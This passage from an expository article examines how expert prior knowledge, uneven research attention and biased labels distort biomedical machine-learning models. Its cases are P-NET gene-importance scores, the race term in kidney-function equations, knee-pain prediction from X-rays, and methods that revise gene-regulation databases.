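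New data do not automatically correct the imbalance. Experiments that measure thousands of genes at once often produce hits among little-studied genes, but according to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, researchers tend to drop these genes when they write up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports the same pattern in a new field, where researchers ignored genes that genome-wide data had linked to COVID-19 unless those genes had already been studied more than others before the pandemic. That study could not yet establish how important the ignored genes were.

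Even explicit, carefully recorded knowledge has large gaps. In *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models*, Lobentanzer, Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues (2024) note that more than 95% of known phosphorylation events, the chemical changes that switch many proteins on and off, have no known function. They regard prior knowledge as a bias that researchers choose to introduce. It is useful when data are scarce but limited by the accuracy of what the field already knows.

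### Important because of its position

When a network is wired according to biological pathways, uneven knowledge can also distort its explanations. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) tested this on P-NET, one of the models that Caranzano and colleagues later rewired at random. P-NET predicts whether prostate cancer has spread, and its neurons represent 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways.

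They replaced the patients' data with artificial data in which every input predicted the label perfectly. No gene was then more informative than any other, so any difference in importance had to come from the network's wiring. Some neurons still received much higher importance scores than others, and these scores were consistent across 50 retrainings with different starting weights. In a second test, they shuffled the labels so that there was no real relationship to learn. The importance scores from this test had a correlation of 0.48 with those from the real data.

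Neurons on many paths through the network received high scores. P-NET already adjusts for the number of direct links, but this did not remove the bias. Well-studied genes probably have more recorded links, so research attention may cause part of the bias, though the study did not measure that separately.

One correction is to subtract the scores obtained with shuffled labels from the real ones. After this correction, AR, a gene central to prostate cancer, kept a high score, while TP53, a famous gene involved in many processes, ended up with a negative one. This shows only that TP53's position in the network is enough to explain its original high score, and TP53 may still be relevant to prostate cancer.

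Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on four kinds of cancer. The raw importance scores for different cancers correlated at 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that much of each explanation was not specific to the cancer. After correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. Subtracting a noisy score would also lower correlations, but Esser-Skala and Fortelny averaged over 51 networks, so noise is a less likely cause.

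Without such controls, a familiar gene at the top of the ranking looks like a success. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* observes that researchers often present confirmation of known relations as evidence that a model is biologically plausible. If the wiring produced the ranking, publishing the result adds to the literature on an already well-known gene without adding evidence.

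### Race in the equation for kidney function

A field can also pay close attention to a feature and still misjudge what it means. Doctors use age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* explains that two widely used equations also included race because earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured kidney function. According to AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the adjustment dates from 1999 and relied on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine.

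This term became established knowledge, although nobody had imposed it through a penalty. Anyone building an informative prior for kidney function in 2010 could have copied its sign and size from the literature.

The adjustment made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than those of other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. According to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, transplant candidates gain priority on the US waiting list only when their estimate falls below 20. If the adjustment adds 16%, it raises a patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, and the patient has to wait for the disease to progress before gaining priority.

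In July 2020, two US kidney organisations formed a task force to reconsider adjusting kidney function estimates for race, a practice more than two decades old. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force compared the options for ten months on six criteria, including accuracy and the consequences for care, and recommended a new equation fitted without race. The US transplant network banned equations that include race on 27 July 2022, according to Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*.

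Removing the race term did not make the errors equal across groups. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* notes that deleting race without refitting the other coefficients leads to a larger underestimate of kidney function in Black adults. Refitting spreads the error across everyone. Suppose the deleted term added 10 points to the estimates for a group that makes up 20% of the data and does not differ from the rest in age, sex or creatinine. Deleting it leaves that group's estimates 10 points too low. Refitting raises everyone's estimate by 2 points, so the group's estimates are 8 points too low and everyone else's are 2 points too high. *CYSTATIN C* reports errors in the same directions for the real equation, which tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others.

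Accuracy alone could not settle the dispute, because the older equation fits some patients better. Measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, helps more than choosing either equation. It gives estimates that do not depend on race, but the test is relatively expensive and not widely available. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* reports that an equation combining cystatin C with creatinine agrees better with measured kidney function and has a smaller bias between racial groups.

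From January 2023, transplant programmes had to correct the harm by going back through old records and crediting Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost because of the adjustment. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) summarises a study of 181,314 candidates, of whom 21,119 had received a median of 1.7 years' credit by June 2025. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began and then declined slowly, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. The study compared trends before and after the policy, so other changes at the same time could have contributed.

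Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit. The study's lead author told AP that some candidates had no earlier diagnosis to correct, and that some transplant centres may have lacked the resources to search old records. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of other specialties have moved away from race-based tools.

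### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Doctors' grades, which machine-learning models often use as labels, can be biased too. Radiologists rate knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old studies of white British patients. Black patients in the US report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Earlier researchers took this as evidence that the extra pain had causes outside the knee, such as stress.

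*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a study that tested this explanation by training a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays, rather than a radiologist's judgement. The researchers developed the network on 25,049 images from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 images from another 1,295 people.

In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The table shows how much of the gap each measure accounted for, along with the gaps by income and education.

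| Measure of severity | Race | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' grade | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network trained on reported pain | 43% | 32% | 30% |

Even within each racial group, the network's predictions tracked pain better than the standard grade did, which it could not have achieved just by recognising race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. The grade and the other features that radiologists commonly record explained only 73% of the variation in its predictions, so it had apparently found something in the knee that radiologists do not record, which the researchers could not identify.

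The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. A network trained without any Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did, while networks trained on diverse sets of the same size reduced it 4.9 times as much.

In a simulation, if surgeons had selected patients with severe pain by a severe network score instead of a severe grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for possible replacement would have risen from 11% to 22%. The simulation doesn't show that the additional patients would benefit from surgery. The network explained only 16% of the overall variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and left more than half of the racial gap in pain unexplained.

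### Why more data of the same kind does not help

An attribution target based on radiologists' knowledge would have pushed this network back towards the features that they already grade. Training on pain scores would at least have counteracted that push, but training on the grades would not.

Suppose a knee's true severity is C + U, where C is what radiologists look for and U is what they miss. They grade only what they look for, so the label is C. The prior comes from their list of known features, which also contains only C. Least squares gives C a weight of 1 and U a weight of 0, with zero training error, so the prior agrees perfectly with the data. A larger sample only increases confidence in these wrong weights. If U is on average one point higher in one group of patients, the model underestimates that group's severity by one point more than everyone else's, and no test against the grades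 can detect this.

Asking more radiologists doesn't help either if they all trained on the same scale, because they share errors, as repeated answers from language models do. A label from a different source, such as patients' reported pain, does help. If reported pain equals C + U plus noise, U gets a weight of 1, and more data make that estimate more precise.

Many labels in medical records come from the same institutions as the expert knowledge. The article on fairness also mentions an algorithm for allocating health resources that may have disadvantaged Black patients by using costs as the measure of need. If a health system spends less on some patients than their illness requires, a model trained on costs will underestimate their needs, and an administrator's expectations about which patients are expensive will seem to confirm the model's estimates.

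### Four possible remedies

One defence of expert priors is that people can inspect them. A bias in training data may stay hidden in thousands of records, but a committee can debate and remove a race coefficient in a published formula. The kidney case supports this defence, but it also shows how long a visible mistake can last. Omissions are harder to notice, because a list of known genes does not show which genes are missing. Some priors are also too large to read, such as OmniPath, a database of gene regulation that contains 113,056 interactions among 2,958 genes.

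Leaving room for unknown features deals with some omissions. For example, a network built to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure, which clinicians get right only about 70% of the time, learned to use a narrowed windpipe, called a saber-sheath trachea, to recognise chronic obstructive lung disease. Wang and colleagues point out that this sign was already known. A model limited to the signs most clinicians would list would have lost information the field already had.

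This works when the omitted feature improves predictions beyond what the listed features provide. The windpipe presumably did, and U would in the knee example if the label were reported pain. Gene B does not, because gene A already carries all its information, so the model gains nothing by using B. Letting the model use unlisted features also lets it use shortcuts, so someone still has to examine which features it learned.

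Researchers can also treat disagreement between the data and the prior as a finding. In their paper on EYE, Wang and colleagues suggest that low agreement between a model's weights and the experts' list can reveal such a conflict. Their results show that this signal is unreliable, since permuting the list reduced agreement sharply on the infection task but much less on the intensive-care task. With genes A and B, agreement would be complete whichever gene caused the outcome, so the signal would miss a mistaken prior.

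Someone also has to interpret a conflict correctly. For years, researchers had reported a mismatch between knee grades and pain, but they had mostly looked for its cause outside the knee.

### Revising the knowledge itself

The most ambitious remedy is to let the data correct the prior, which can have many gaps and errors. Xiang and Ai (2025), in *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction*, compared databases of gene regulation with experiments that switch genes on or off. Between 42% and 71% of the relations in the experimental data were missing from the databases, and at least 14% contradicted them. Some of these conflicts may come from errors in the experiments.

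Li and Wu (2024), in *Learning to refine domain knowledge for biological network inference*, train a neural network to recognise errors in a network of known links. They simulate about 4,000 datasets from synthetic networks, corrupt each network by randomly adding and deleting links, and train the neural network to recover the true links from the data and the corrupted version. They then apply the trained neural network to real data and a real database.

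Their real test used 11 proteins, which form 55 pairs. An accepted reference network links 17 of these pairs. Measured against the reference, CORUM, a database of proteins that bind together, has 20 errors: 8 missing links and 12 extra ones. The method correctly judged whether CORUM was right for 78% of pairs. Its F1 score was 0.70, which corresponds to finding about 14 of the 20 errors and raising about 6 false alarms. Assuming that CORUM had no errors would have been right for 64% of pairs. An older method was slightly more accurate, at 82%, but had a lower F1 score of 0.67.

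Some of these "errors" are differences in meaning, since two proteins can bind without one controlling the other. The corrected knowledge also helped little in finding the direction of each link. On a scale from 0 to 1, average precision was 0.20 without a prior, 0.21 with CORUM, and 0.24 to 0.25 with artificially corrupted versions of the reference network. Li and Wu report F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.78 for detecting the artificial errors, both with 80% accuracy. These figures are hard to interpret because together they imply that at least 27% and 35% of pairs were wrong, while the stated error rates were 10% and 25%.

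Xiang and Ai's method, ALIGNED, makes one prediction from the data and another from the database, and learns which to rely on more for each gene. It then revises the database to fit the combined predictions, using an L1 penalty to keep the number of changes small. To test the revision step, they corrupted OmniPath at random and tried to recover the original from simulated data. The F1 score of the recovered interactions stayed above 0.7 with up to 40% corruption.

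In a placebo test of the whole method, ALIGNED was given a random network in place of the real knowledge. It then relied on the data and predicted held-out experiments better, with an F1 score of 0.56 compared with 0.51 for the version with real knowledge. Xiang and Ai still prefer the version with real knowledge because their main measure also includes agreement with the database. Including agreement makes sense if the database is right, but where the database is wrong, a model scores higher for repeating the field's mistakes.

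Both methods faced random errors, whereas uneven research attention produces systematic ones, such as missing links for little-studied genes. ALIGNED partly allows for this by giving more weight to the database for genes with many annotations and more weight to the data for the rest. That should help with little-studied genes, but it also makes the database's mistakes about well-studied genes harder to correct.

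Neither method can separate A from B if the two always vary together in the data. An experiment that switches off one gene at a time can separate them, because only switching off B would affect the disease. But someone has to choose which genes to test. One of the human datasets that Xiang and Ai used measures responses in thousands of genes but changes the activity of only 102. If researchers pick those from the genes they already know, B will probably not be among them.
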